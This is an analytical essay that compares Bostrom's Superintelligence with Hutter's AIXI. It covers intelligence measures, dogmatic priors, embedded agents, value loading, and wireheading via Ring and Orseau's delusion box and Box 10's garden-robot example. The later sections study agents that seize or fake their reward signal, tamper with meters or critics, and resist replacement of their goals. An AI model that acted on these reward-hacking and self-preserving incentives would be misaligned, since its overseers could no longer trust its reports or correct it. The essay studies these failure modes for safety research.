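Bostrom does not name AIXI in Box 1, but his endnote on the Solomonoff probability cites Hutter's 2005 book (ch. 1, n. 30), and he thanks Hutter in the acknowledgments for extensive discussions. Box 10, in the chapter on how to give a machine its values, is closer to AIXI (pp. 194–196). In it, Bostrom gives an equation for an optimal "reinforcement learner", which chooses the action with the highest expected sum of rewards from the present step to the last. The division into steps and the letters for actions and percepts match Hutter's. Bostrom leaves the agent's probability function open, so the equation covers a family of agents. With Hutter's prior, it is almost the same as AIXI's equation.

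The most important difference between AIXI and the agent in Box 1 is reward. The utility function in Box 1 assigns a number to a whole possible world, including facts that the agent never observes. AIXI adds up numbers that arrive in its percepts. Suppose an agent runs a hospital with a thousand patients. In one outcome, the patients recover. In another, they die, but a faulty database reports that they recovered, and the agent receives the same observations and rewards as in the first outcome for the rest of its existence. A utility function over worlds can rate the first outcome far above the second. AIXI's total is the same in both, so it has no reason to prefer the recoveries. This is the underlying cause of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal.

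Hutter used rewards because he expected humans to eventually be the agent's environment, and he wanted them to be able to tell it what is good and bad. A person can press a reward button without being able to write down a utility function over everything that might happen.

Box 1's agent becomes a reward maximizer if each world's utility equals the total reward the agent receives in it. The reverse doesn't always work, because a function of the percepts can't assign different utilities to two worlds in which all the percepts are the same. In Box 10, Bostrom starts from the reinforcement learner and replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's entire history of actions and percepts. He then replaces that function with one over possible worlds, which gives the decision rule of Box 1 again.

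AIXI and Box 1's agent also plan differently. AIXI's equation has a maximum for every remaining step, while Box 1's has only one, for the agent's next action. Box 1's agent still takes distant consequences into account, because a possible world includes the whole future and everything in it can count towards that world's utility. But the future also includes the agent's own later actions, which Box 1's agent has to predict like any other event. The equation in Box 10 treats later actions the same way.

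The two-button machine shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent of this kind has three steps left and expects to choose its second and third presses by tossing a coin. If it presses right first, its expected total is 0.5 in environment 1 and 2.5 in environment 2, which averages about 1.17. If it presses left first, the average is about 1.33. It therefore presses left and learns nothing, because it doesn't expect to use what it would learn from pressing right. If it instead correctly predicts that it will make the best choice at each later step, as AIXI always assumes about itself, it presses right and its expected total is 1.67, the same as AIXI's.

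The two agents also draw different conclusions from their own actions. Box 1's agent updates its probabilities as if it had just observed itself acting, so making a doctor's appointment could become evidence of being ill. In AIXI, the action is an input to each program, and a program's weight depends only on its length and whether it fits the percepts so far. Suppose one program simulates a healthy patient and another a sick one. Making an appointment doesn't change the weight of either program, and only what the doctor finds can, so in this case AIXI agrees with causal decision theory.

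The two agents therefore use different kinds of hypotheses. Each hypothesis of Box 1's agent is a possible world containing one fixed series of actions, while each of AIXI's is a program containing a response to every action the agent might take. A possible world also specifies whether distant stars exist, whereas an AIXI program has to output only the agent's percepts. The program may simulate the stars if that is the simplest way to get the right image from a telescope, but a program that produced the same image without them would fit the evidence equally well.

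Lastly, Bostrom lets the programmers build background knowledge into the prior. AIXI starts with only a preference for short programs and has to learn everything else from its percepts.

AIXI is therefore close to being one version of the agent in Box 1, with total reward as its utility function and a causal view of its own actions. Conclusions about learning mostly apply to both agents, but conclusions about motives often don't. For example, an argument that AIXI would seize control of its reward signal doesn't apply to an agent whose utility function gives that signal no value. An agent that wants paperclips to exist also has to care about the accuracy of its sensors in a way that AIXI does not.

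### The Legg-Hutter measure

The theory also gave Hutter a way to compare agents. Shane Legg, his doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, worked with him on a definition that Legg put informally as follows: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Bostrom quotes this sentence in an endnote and writes that one can compare it with his own definition of superintelligence (ch. 2, n. 1, p. 265). Legg and Hutter published the mathematical version in 2007:

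Υ(π) = Σ_µ 2^(−K(µ)) · V(π, µ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action after every possible history. The sum runs over all environments µ that a program could compute, each of which has its own way of assigning rewards. V(π, µ) is the agent's expected total reward in µ. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1 in every environment so that the sum stays finite. K(µ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of µ, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

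Suppose the two versions of the button machine were the only environments, with three presses in each. Dividing the payouts by 3 keeps every total at or below 1. A policy of always pressing left scores 0.5, and always pressing right scores about 0.33. Trying right once and then staying with the better button scores about 0.56. An agent that knew from the start which machine it had would score about 0.67, but no policy can achieve this because the first press must be the same in both environments.

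AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because it maximizes essentially the same weighted sum that defines the score. Anyone who doubts that the sum captures intelligence therefore has no independent reason to accept AIXI as the most intelligent agent. AIXI can also do worse than another agent in a particular environment. In environment 1, always pressing left earns 1.5, while AIXI presses right first and earns only 1.

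Hutter had earlier proposed a stricter comparison, in which one policy is at least as intelligent as another only if its expected reward is at least as high after every possible history. This test leaves many pairs of policies unranked. For example, always pressing left is better than always pressing right at the start, but worse after the right button has given a reward of 1. The Legg-Hutter score avoids such gaps by measuring each policy's expected reward only from the start.

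Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with people, in domains that people care about. The Legg-Hutter measure counts performance in every computable environment, with no reference to people. Vast numbers of these environments would interest nobody, and a simple puzzle gets more weight than a complicated task such as running a hospital. An agent could therefore score higher on this measure without becoming any more useful or dangerous to us.

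### AIXI as the end of a scale

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, uses the Legg-Hutter measure to describe how far AI might go beyond human ability. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is well above that, and AIXI is at the upper end of the scale, which no real system can reach.

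They illustrate their high requirements for superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. A superintelligence should reliably do better than such groups on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine that only matched human experts in every field would fall between their two categories.

Genewein and colleagues argue that one can study superintelligence from two directions. One is to extrapolate from today's systems, which risks missing how later ones will differ. The other is to start from AIXI, which provides an upper bound, since one can prove things about it without knowing how a superintelligence will be built. For example, Solomonoff's method makes the fewest prediction errors on average over all computable environments, which limits how much any system could learn from a given amount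 of data. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine.

They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a finished language model. AIXI is a method of learning, and it has learned nothing before its first percept. A language model would easily beat it in a quiz about capital cities, because the model has already trained on a large part of the internet. A fair comparison would give AIXI the same text first. Even then, a more specialized system might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI's advantage is certain only when the range of tasks is wide enough.

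Genewein and colleagues don't assign numbers to the scale and instead locate AGI and ASI by comparing them with people, much as Bostrom did in 2014. No program can compute the Legg-Hutter score exactly, and they write that they don't use it literally. Their theoretical reason for treating intelligence as a continuum is that some algorithms approximate AIXI more closely as they get more computing power. But they note that for the brute-force versions, the computation needed for steady improvement grows very rapidly. For AIXItl, doubling the computation increases the maximum program length by only one bit.

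We also don't know how far the top of the scale is above human ability, or how hard it would be to reach. A sensible person with three presses of the button machine would try the right button once and then stay with the better one, as AIXI does. The measure gives simple environments so much weight that people might already score fairly close to AIXI and still fall far behind a superintelligence at science or war.

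## Is AIXI a sound standard of intelligence?

AIXI's choices and the Legg-Hutter score both depend on program lengths, which depend on the programming language, and Hutter's theory doesn't fix the language. In the example of the colored lights, the program for world A (always green) took 3 bits and the program for world C (two greens, then always red) took 5. Suppose another language reverses these lengths. After two greens, A then has a probability of 1/5 and C has 4/5. The bet on a third green light, which wins 10 or loses 30, had an expected utility of 2 in the first language. In the second it has 1/5 × 10 − 4/5 × 30 = −22, so an agent using that language declines the bet, even though it has seen the same lights and followed the same rules as the first agent.

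For prediction, the choice of language does little lasting harm. A translator of fixed length lets any universal language run programs from another, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length to any program. Because of this result, called the invariance theorem, Solomonoff's limit on the number of wrong predictions also changes only by a constant. In the example, both agents see the third light whether or not they bet, and it settles the question for both. An agent whose actions affect what it observes has no such guarantee.

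### A prior that punishes exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of the programming language that defines AIXI's prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed rule of behavior and never discover that something else would bring more reward. They called such a prior "dogmatic".

In the example of the machine with two buttons, the left button always gives a reward of 0.5, while the right button gives 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. In a third environment, the left button also gives 0.5, but a single press of the right button stops all rewards for good. If the programs for environments 2 and 3 are each one bit longer than the program for environment 1, the three environments have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

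With m steps left, always pressing left earns m/2. Pressing right first and then acting optimally earns (m − 1)/2 in environment 1, m in environment 2 and nothing in environment 3. The expected total is m/2 − 1/4, so AIXI presses left however many steps remain. Experience can't correct this, because all three programs predict a reward of 0.5 from the left button, so pressing it never changes their probabilities. If the machine is really environment 2, AIXI gives up half of the available reward on every step, even though it correctly predicts everything it sees.

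Leike and Hutter's proof does the same for any policy π that a program can compute, such as "do nothing". They scale rewards so that the agent's expected future reward always lies between 0 and 1. They start from an ordinary universal prior and define a new environment that behaves as this prior predicts as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, the environment gives a reward of 0 at that step and every later one. They then build a second prior that gives the new environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is any small positive number. With ε = 0.01, the new environment gets about 99% of the total weight. The second prior is still universal, because every environment that had a positive probability under the ordinary prior still has one.

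While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so Bayes' theorem keeps the probability of the punishing environment at 99%. Deviating earns nothing if the punishing environment is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most about 0.0099. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice as long as the agent expects it to earn more than 0.01. An agent that expects less may deviate, because it would give up little reward by doing so.

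This result undermines the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score only if the score uses the same language as AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score in another language. AIXI can also score badly if we keep it fixed and change the language of the score. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and 1 forever otherwise. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and some other policy scores at least 0.99. In a suitable language, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

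Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result holds in any language, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, one can define an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the first point where they differ. They concluded that no objective and non-trivial optimality result for AIXI remained.

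Defenders can reply that the dogmatic language is contrived, since nobody would choose one with a specially short program for eternal punishment, but it is hard to say what makes a language natural. One proposal is to require short translators between the chosen language and a standard one. But for ε = 0.01, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic language needs a translator of only 7 bits to run the standard language. In the other direction, the translator's length grows with the complexity of π, so the requirement can still allow a simple dogma. Someone would also have to pick the standard language. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but found that the calculation has no solution.

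A better reply limits the kind of environment, because the threat depends on mistakes that last forever. Suppose the agent knows that it can always get from any state of its environment to any other, and that what happens next depends only on the current state and its action. If it also looks further and further ahead, a Bayesian agent's behavior approaches the best possible. A video game that restarts after every defeat is roughly this kind of environment, but a hospital isn't, because some harm to patients is permanent.

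One can also force the agent to explore. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp works this way, and its average performance approaches the best possible in any language. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The dogmatic AIXI reasons correctly from its prior. Someone who believed that the right button had a one in four chance of ending all rewards would be justified in not pressing it. But a prior can be harmful even if it rules nothing out. Bostrom expects different priors to lead to similar posteriors, but whether they do also depends on which data the agent is willing to collect.

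### An agent outside its world

A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and other agents in that world may be trying to predict it, but none of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses includes AIXI itself.

The theorems about Bayesian learning require a "grain of truth", meaning that the true environment must have a positive prior probability. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that programs can generate, and no program can compute AIXI. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses, and nothing guarantees that either will learn to predict the other. Adding the missing agent doesn't solve the problem, because if agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. Agent 2 then has to add the new policy, which may change its own, and so on.

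The related objection that AIXI can't represent its own destruction is only partly right, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make clear in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some programs stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of killing the agent first. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always choosing the safe action then has an expected value of 1, compared with 2/3 for always choosing the risky one, so an agent that knows the environment chooses the safe action. Death counts as receiving no more reward, so an agent whose rewards were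 all negative would seek it.

AIXI can therefore represent an action that ends its percepts, but it can't represent damage to its own reasoning, because in every hypothesis its actions come from outside the simulated world. For example, it could foresee that a fire would cut off its rewards, but not that damage to its memory would make it plan badly.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes each of the agent's hypotheses a whole universe, a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent therefore predicts its own behavior along with everything else. This makes it more like the agent in Box 1, whose possible worlds also include its own actions. Its actions are again evidence about the rest of the world.

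Suppose two copies of the same agent must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does, so agents that count only what their actions cause both defect and get 1 point each. An embedded agent that is certain its copy will make the same choice compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is rational, which defenders of causal decision theory would dispute. They also prove that, under a simplicity prior, an agent's behavior always carries some information about its environment, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

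To have a grain of truth, these agents need a set of universes that includes agents reasoning about that same set. Meulemans and colleagues construct one with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Programs can use it to find the probabilities of what other programs will do, including programs that use the same oracle. This could lead to a paradox, because a program could use the oracle to check whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. To avoid this, the oracle answers randomly when the probability is exactly at the threshold. In this example it answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program prints 1 half of the time and there is no contradiction.

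Other researchers had introduced this kind of oracle, called a "reflective oracle", in 2015. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, with such an oracle, universes containing their agents are among the agents' own hypotheses, provided the environment can also run on a machine with the oracle. The agents' predictions then converge to the true probabilities of what they go on to observe. But this oracle gives arbitrary probabilities to programs that never produce an answer. Meulemans and colleagues also devised an oracle that leaves such programs out. Agents using it must all share the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. No computer can implement either oracle exactly.

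Embedding does not remove dogmatic beliefs either. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, each agent can hold beliefs that make its own policy seem optimal and that its observations will never contradict.

The oracles also don't account for a real agent being much smaller than its world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from this limit and models the agent as a finite machine inside an environment that can simulate any computation. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. An agent there would be a pattern of cells, and the pattern's size would limit what the agent could store and compute.

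An agent like this may not have enough memory to store the best fixed policy, so it may do better to keep replacing what it has learned. To measure how well an agent can do this, Lewandowski and colleagues define "interactivity" as the Kolmogorov complexity of its future behavior minus the complexity of that behavior given its past. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to 0, because its future behavior is simple even without knowledge of its past. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores close to 0, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent that memorizes a random string of 1,000 bits and later recites it scores about 1,000, but it needs enough memory to hold the string.

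Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent trying to maximize a computable version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because the computable version measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors. In their tests, small networks observed only their own actions. Deep networks with purely linear layers sustained their interactivity and did better when they were larger, while ordinary nonlinear networks did not.

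This replaces reward with a different objective, so it doesn't repair AIXI. But it suggests that matching AIXI may be the wrong aim for a finite agent. AIXI has unlimited memory, whereas a small agent may have to forget old information to make room for something more useful.

### Other candidates for the ideal

AIXI predicts percepts and then plans which actions will bring the most reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI whose hypotheses instead directly predict the return, which is the total reward that will follow a given action, with later rewards counting for less. After AIQI sees how much reward followed, it updates the probabilities of these hypotheses by Bayes' theorem. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, without planning ahead, but occasionally acts at random. Researchers call this approach "model-free" because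 the agent has no explicit model of its environment, and it dominates practical reinforcement learning.

Kim and Lee proved that, for any margin ε, AIQI can be set up so that its expected future reward eventually stays within ε of the best possible from its current position. AIXI doesn't have this property. Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no agent that acts without randomness can achieve it for every margin below 1/4. AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward under its own prior, and AIQI eventually comes within ε of that maximum too.

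The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its returns. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's future actions, and therefore on the hypotheses themselves. Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to meet this condition. Rewards must also lose at least a fixed percentage of their weight with each step, and AIQI must never stop exploring. If ε is 0.1 and rewards lose 1% of their weight with each step, then for the theorem to hold, AIQI must predict returns over about 900 steps and can choose at random at most once in 10,000 steps.

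Even this much randomness would correct a false dogma, because AIQI would eventually press the right button and find that nothing terrible happened. But it would also press the button if the threat were real. With ten actions available, one of them fatal, it would take the fatal one by chance about once in 100,000 steps, even if it were certain that the action was fatal. The theorem would still hold afterwards, because the best possible future reward would then be zero, which is what AIQI would receive.

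AIQI also does worse than AIXI at learning from someone else's actions, because it learns what return follows when that person keeps acting. From the games of a chess player who always wasted a winning position, it might conclude that winning positions are worth nothing. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail in this way even where some policy would learn to act optimally, whereas Hutter had proved that AIXI succeeds whenever any policy can.

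These results show that an agent can be close to optimal in the long run without an explicit model of the world. Such an agent may still need knowledge of the world. For example, a program that accurately predicts the returns of chess moves may have to represent the board in some form.

Wyeth and Hutter change a different part of AIXI, replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's entire history of actions and percepts, as Bostrom does at one stage of Box 10. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make very little difference to it. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first presses a button. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one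 more step always earns more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

The new agent also needs a rule for the missing probability. If that probability represents death, the utility function has to give a value to histories that end early. If it only represents ignorance about what comes next, the agent can assume the worst possible continuation. When rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst continuation has no further reward, so both rules give the same values as the usual theory. Otherwise they can differ. Wyeth and Hutter proved that under the pessimistic rule, a program can approach the agent's expected utility from below if it can do the same for the environment's probabilities and the utility function, though this can fail if the missing probability represents death. They don't claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance.

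Their generalization still covers only what the agent does and observes, so it leaves the problem of the hospital's faulty database unsolved.

### What survives as a standard

The theory is soundest for prediction, where changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. That number can be large, so a few early mistakes don't show that a system learns badly. But if a system keeps mispredicting a simple pattern after a very large amount of data, a different choice of language can no longer explain the errors.

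A tester can compare a system's actions with the ideal only after choosing a prior, and can make that choice openly. Suppose a tester builds many two-button machines, two-thirds matching environment 1 and one-third matching environment 2, and allows three presses on each. No strategy can expect to average more than about 1.67 per machine. A system that averages 1.5 does no better than one that always presses left, and a system that averages 1.65 could gain almost nothing more. The programming language doesn't matter here because the tester has fixed how common each kind of machine is. The result measures how well the system does on these machines, and anyone extending it to other tasks has to argue that they are similar.

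A tester also can't tell from a low score alone why a system did badly. A system that never presses the right button may be bad at planning, or it may plan well but expect a punishment. The tester could show it that the button is safe and run the test again. If the system then starts pressing the right button, the problem was probably its prior.

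## Where do the agent's goals come from in the book?

The agent in Box 1 can't choose anything without a utility function, and Bostrom assumes there that it has one. Chapter 12, "Acquiring values", is about how a real machine could get one. Bostrom defines the value-loading problem as how to give an artificial agent a value that it will pursue as a final goal, meaning for its own sake (p. 185). He thinks this problem would remain even if we knew how to make machines intelligent (p. 186).

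Timing makes it harder to give an AI a goal such as justice or happiness. Early in its development, the AI may have no concept of either for programmers to point to. A superintelligent AI will have such concepts, but it may resist any attempt to change its goals. In Chapter 7, Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal. For example, an AI that wants paperclips would expect fewer of them to exist if programmers made it care about justice instead.

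### Writing the goal down

The most direct method would be to write a number next to every possible world, but even the worlds in Box 1 that contain only a screen are too many to list. Bostrom says a complete table is out of the question for anything much more complicated than tic-tac-toe (p. 185). The programmer instead needs a formula that gives a value for any world.

Some goals have a short formula. If we wanted a machine to calculate digits of pi and didn't care about anything else it did, we could give it a point for each correct digit. Bostrom thinks explicit coding might work for a goal this simple (p. 187).

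Suppose the programmer wants the AI to promote happiness. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. Defining it as the enjoyment of human potential adds more terms, which must themselves be defined until everything is expressed in terms the language does contain, such as arithmetic operations and memory addresses (p. 186). A programmer might settle for counting smiles, treating a mouth as smiling when its corners are higher than its center and finding the corners by comparing the brightness of neighboring pixels. A computer can run this definition, but it would count a photograph of a smile and miss a happy person with a straight face. In Chapter 8, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to make us smile and which paralyzes our facial muscles into permanent smiles (p. 120).

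Bostrom thinks we underestimate the difficulty of coding human values because we don't notice how complex they are. Finding a pepper jar in a kitchen also feels easy, although the brain does an enormous amount of work to turn signals from the eyes into a scene with a jar in it (p. 186). For a superintelligence meant to act freely in the world and protect any plausible human value, he concludes that coding the complete goal seems "hopelessly out of reach" (p. 187). In an endnote, he finds it just about conceivable that more reusable software could one day make values easier to code, just as a programmer can already build a webcam program that counts different faces by combining existing software (n. 5, p. 290).

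### A goal that someone still has to specify

In Chapter 12, Bostrom discusses eight methods of giving an AI its goals. In the first, explicit coding, programmers write the goal directly into the AI. He rejects this method for complex values but thinks it may suit more limited goals, such as keeping an AI's activities and its use of resources small (p. 207).

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand human intentions easily. He thinks the hard part is making it care about them (p. 196). An AI with the goal of making us happy might know that we didn't want electrodes in our brains. It would implant them anyway if that best achieved its goal, because its goal is happiness as the code defines it, not as the programmers meant it (p. 121).

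Bostrom did keep the idea that a goal is a distinct part of the machine and that someone has to specify it, at least indirectly. In one of his methods, motivational scaffolding, programmers give a young AI a simple temporary goal and replace it once the AI has better concepts. The AI might resist the replacement, so Bostrom suggests that the temporary goal could include welcoming the programmers' guidance (p. 191). The plan only makes sense if the programmers can replace the goal without rebuilding the rest of the AI.

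Box 11 describes a less direct method, which Bostrom credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI starts with the goal of bringing about a property called F. It knows little about F except that the programmers are probably trying to describe it when they talk about "friendliness". They can tell the AI that misleading them is unfriendly, and the AI treats this as a probable hypothesis about F, which later evidence could overturn (pp. 197–198). Someone still has to write the code that makes F the goal and has the AI treat the programmers' statements as evidence about F, even though nobody has to define friendliness.

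Other writers at the time had the same kind of machine in mind. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which Bostrom cites on the complexity of values, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explained that they meant a future AI with a utility function over states of affairs, not the reinforcement learning agents of their day. A later name for this design is "wrapper mind". *AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes it as an agent that maximizes a fixed utility function and receives no feedback that could change it, and gives AIXI as the standard example. One could replace such an agent's utility function without changing its code for learning and planning.

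### The case against reinforcement learning

Programmers could write a test and search for a machine that passes it, instead of defining a goal. Evolution did something similar when it produced humans and their values. But Bostrom warns that a powerful search can find a design that passes the test in a way nobody wanted. A safe test would have to capture everything we care about, and writing one would require solving the value-loading problem (p. 188).

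Reinforcement learning looks more promising, because a trainer can reward a good result without being able to define it. Bostrom knew that agents trained this way often learn to make evaluations of their own. A backgammon program, for example, gradually improves its estimates of how good each position is. He argues that these estimates aren't new final goals, because the program rates a position highly when it tends to lead to a win and so to a reward, and would lower the rating if the position started leading to defeats. Insofar as the program has a final goal, that goal is always to maximize future reward (p. 188).

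A robot that wants reward will clean a kitchen for as long as cleaning is the best way to get it. Once the robot understands where its reward comes from, it can consider taking control of the source. Bostrom therefore thinks wireheading is likely in any reinforcement learner that understands the world well enough (p. 189). Trainers can physically keep a weak agent away from its reward channel, but a strong agent has a strong incentive to stop depending on them, so he calls our relationship with a reinforcement learner "fundamentally antagonistic" (p. 194).

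The term "wireheading" comes from the science fiction writer Larry Niven, who based it on experiments with electrical stimulation of the brain's reward areas (n. 5, p. 282). Bostrom argues that a wireheading AI could still be dangerous, even though the term suggests an addict who has lost interest in the world. The AI would aim to keep its reward signal going, and it could always use more resources to protect the signal, build backups, or look for unknown threats (pp. 122–123). He accepts that AIs of some designs might stop functioning when they discovered wireheading, but he wouldn't rely on it (n. 7, p. 282).

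Moving the reward inside the machine doesn't solve the problem. In "actor–critic" systems, one module chooses actions and another evaluates them. Bostrom points out that a sufficiently capable actor could reduce the critic's disapproval to zero by altering the critic or removing it (p. 194).

Bostrom says reinforcement learning could still have a place in a safe AI if the AI's overall motivation were not to maximize reward, although someone would have to supply that motivation by other means (p. 189). More importantly, he notes in an endnote that Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in the field, defined reinforcement learning as a type of problem rather than a type of agent. An agent with a quite different final goal might be good at such problems and have no interest in wireheading. Bostrom says his argument is about methods where one can think of the agent as having reward as its final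 goal, which he believed covered most methods then in use (n. 9, pp. 290–291). Because the argument assumes this description of the agent, it can't show that training with rewards produces an agent that fits it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out what agents modeled on AIXI would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and its surroundings, and that the agent can program to replace any of its observations. They compared four agents that differed in what they maximized.

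Once the reinforcement learner is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes a full reward in every world without a box. The first amount is larger when p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time p passes 2/3. If r is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. Raising r delays wireheading but doesn't prevent it, as long as r stays below 1 and the agent can become almost certain that the box exists.

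The second agent has a goal that it can reach only once, and it judges success by its observations. Each step it takes halves the value of success. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly, but could have the box show it the right observations in two. Honest success is worth 1/1,024 and faked success 1/4, so the agent prefers the box if the probability that the box exists is above 1/256. An agent given a goal instead of a reward signal can still prefer to fake success if it judges success only by its observations.

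The third agent tries to predict its next observation, so it makes the box produce something perfectly predictable. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge, leaves the box alone, because it can't learn anything about the world from observations it programmed. Ring and Orseau argued this last case for a version of the agent that already knows which environment it is in, and they expected the learning version to behave similarly.

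They then let the environment rewrite the agents' code. In a simplified case, the only program that could replace the reinforcement learner was one that always set the reward to 0. The best possible reinforcement learner then behaved exactly like an agent whose only goal was to preserve its own code. It also kept receiving information about the outside world, since it only needed to fake the reward. This supports Bostrom's view that an AI could keep defending itself after taking control of its reward.

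Ring and Orseau offered these results as informal arguments, not full proofs, and no computer could run their agents. The results show what follows from having a certain goal, but not how an agent would come to have it. Ring and Orseau suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. But this would leave the value-loading problem unsolved, because an agent that wanted only information would have no reason of its own to care what happened to people.

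### Three agents in Box 10

In Box 10 (pp. 194–196), Bostrom describes a series of agents that maximize different things. He adapted much of the box from *Learning What to Value* (Dewey 2011). Below, *a* (Bostrom's *y*) is the action the agent is considering at step *k*, and *h* is a history of everything the agent does and perceives from its first step to its last, *m*.

The reward maximizer, which is AIXI if it has Hutter's prior, chooses

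arg max_a Σ_h (rₖ + … + rₘ) · P(h | past, a).

In words, it takes the action with the highest expected total reward from now on.

The second agent, the "observation-utility maximizer", replaces the rewards with a utility function U over whole histories:

arg max_a Σ_h U(h) · P(h | past, a).

Bostrom says this could avoid wireheading, because the utility function could subtract points from any history that showed signs of self-deception. Ring and Orseau's second agent also had a utility function and still used the delusion box, but its utility depended only on its observations. Bostrom's utility function also depends on actions, so programming the box can lose points. The designer would have to recognize in advance every combination of actions and observations that amounts to cheating. Bostrom calls specifying a suitable function "forbiddingly difficult" (p. 195).

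Assigning utilities to possible worlds may be more natural, and it brings back the decision rule of Box 1. Bill Hibbard proposed a practical form of this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), in which the agent learns a model of its environment and the utility function applies to the model instead of the raw observations. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter agree that such an agent has no reason to wirehead, but point out that someone still has to write the function. If the model is a neural network whose workings nobody understands, the designers may not know which part represents a happy person.

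Bostrom's third agent, the value learner, doesn't know which utility function is the right one, and treats this as another fact to find out:

arg max_a Σ_w P(w | E, a) · Σ_U U(w) · P(V(U) | w).

Here w is a possible world and E is all the agent's evidence. The second sum runs over all the utility functions that might be right. V is the "value criterion", the standard a utility function must meet to be the right one, such as "U describes what the owner wants", and V(U) is the claim that U meets it. For each world, the agent weights the value each utility function assigns to that world by the probability that the function is the right one there, and adds up the results. It then weights the total by the probability of the world, as in Box 1. Dewey's original formula uses histories instead of worlds (n. 16, p. 291).

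Suppose a robot looks after a garden for a day. The grass is long, and the owner wants either a short lawn or a meadow of wildflowers. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting the short lawn. In the evening, the owner enters a score into a meter, 10 if the garden is as she wanted and 0 if it isn't. The robot can mow at once, or it can ask her first and do as she says, which annoys her and loses the robot one point. It can also spend the day rewiring the meter to show 10, leaving the grass as it is.

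The reward maximizer's goal is a high number on the meter. The designer of the observation-utility maximizer assumed that everyone likes a short lawn, so the agent's utility function gives −100 to any history in which the robot tampers with the meter or the camera, 10 to any other history that ends with a camera image of short grass, and 0 to the rest. For the value learner, the right utility function is the one that describes what the owner wanted that morning, including not being disturbed.

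| Plan | Reward maximizer | Observation-utility maximizer | Value learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewire the meter | 10 | −100 | 4 |
| Mow at once | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 9 | 6 | 9 |

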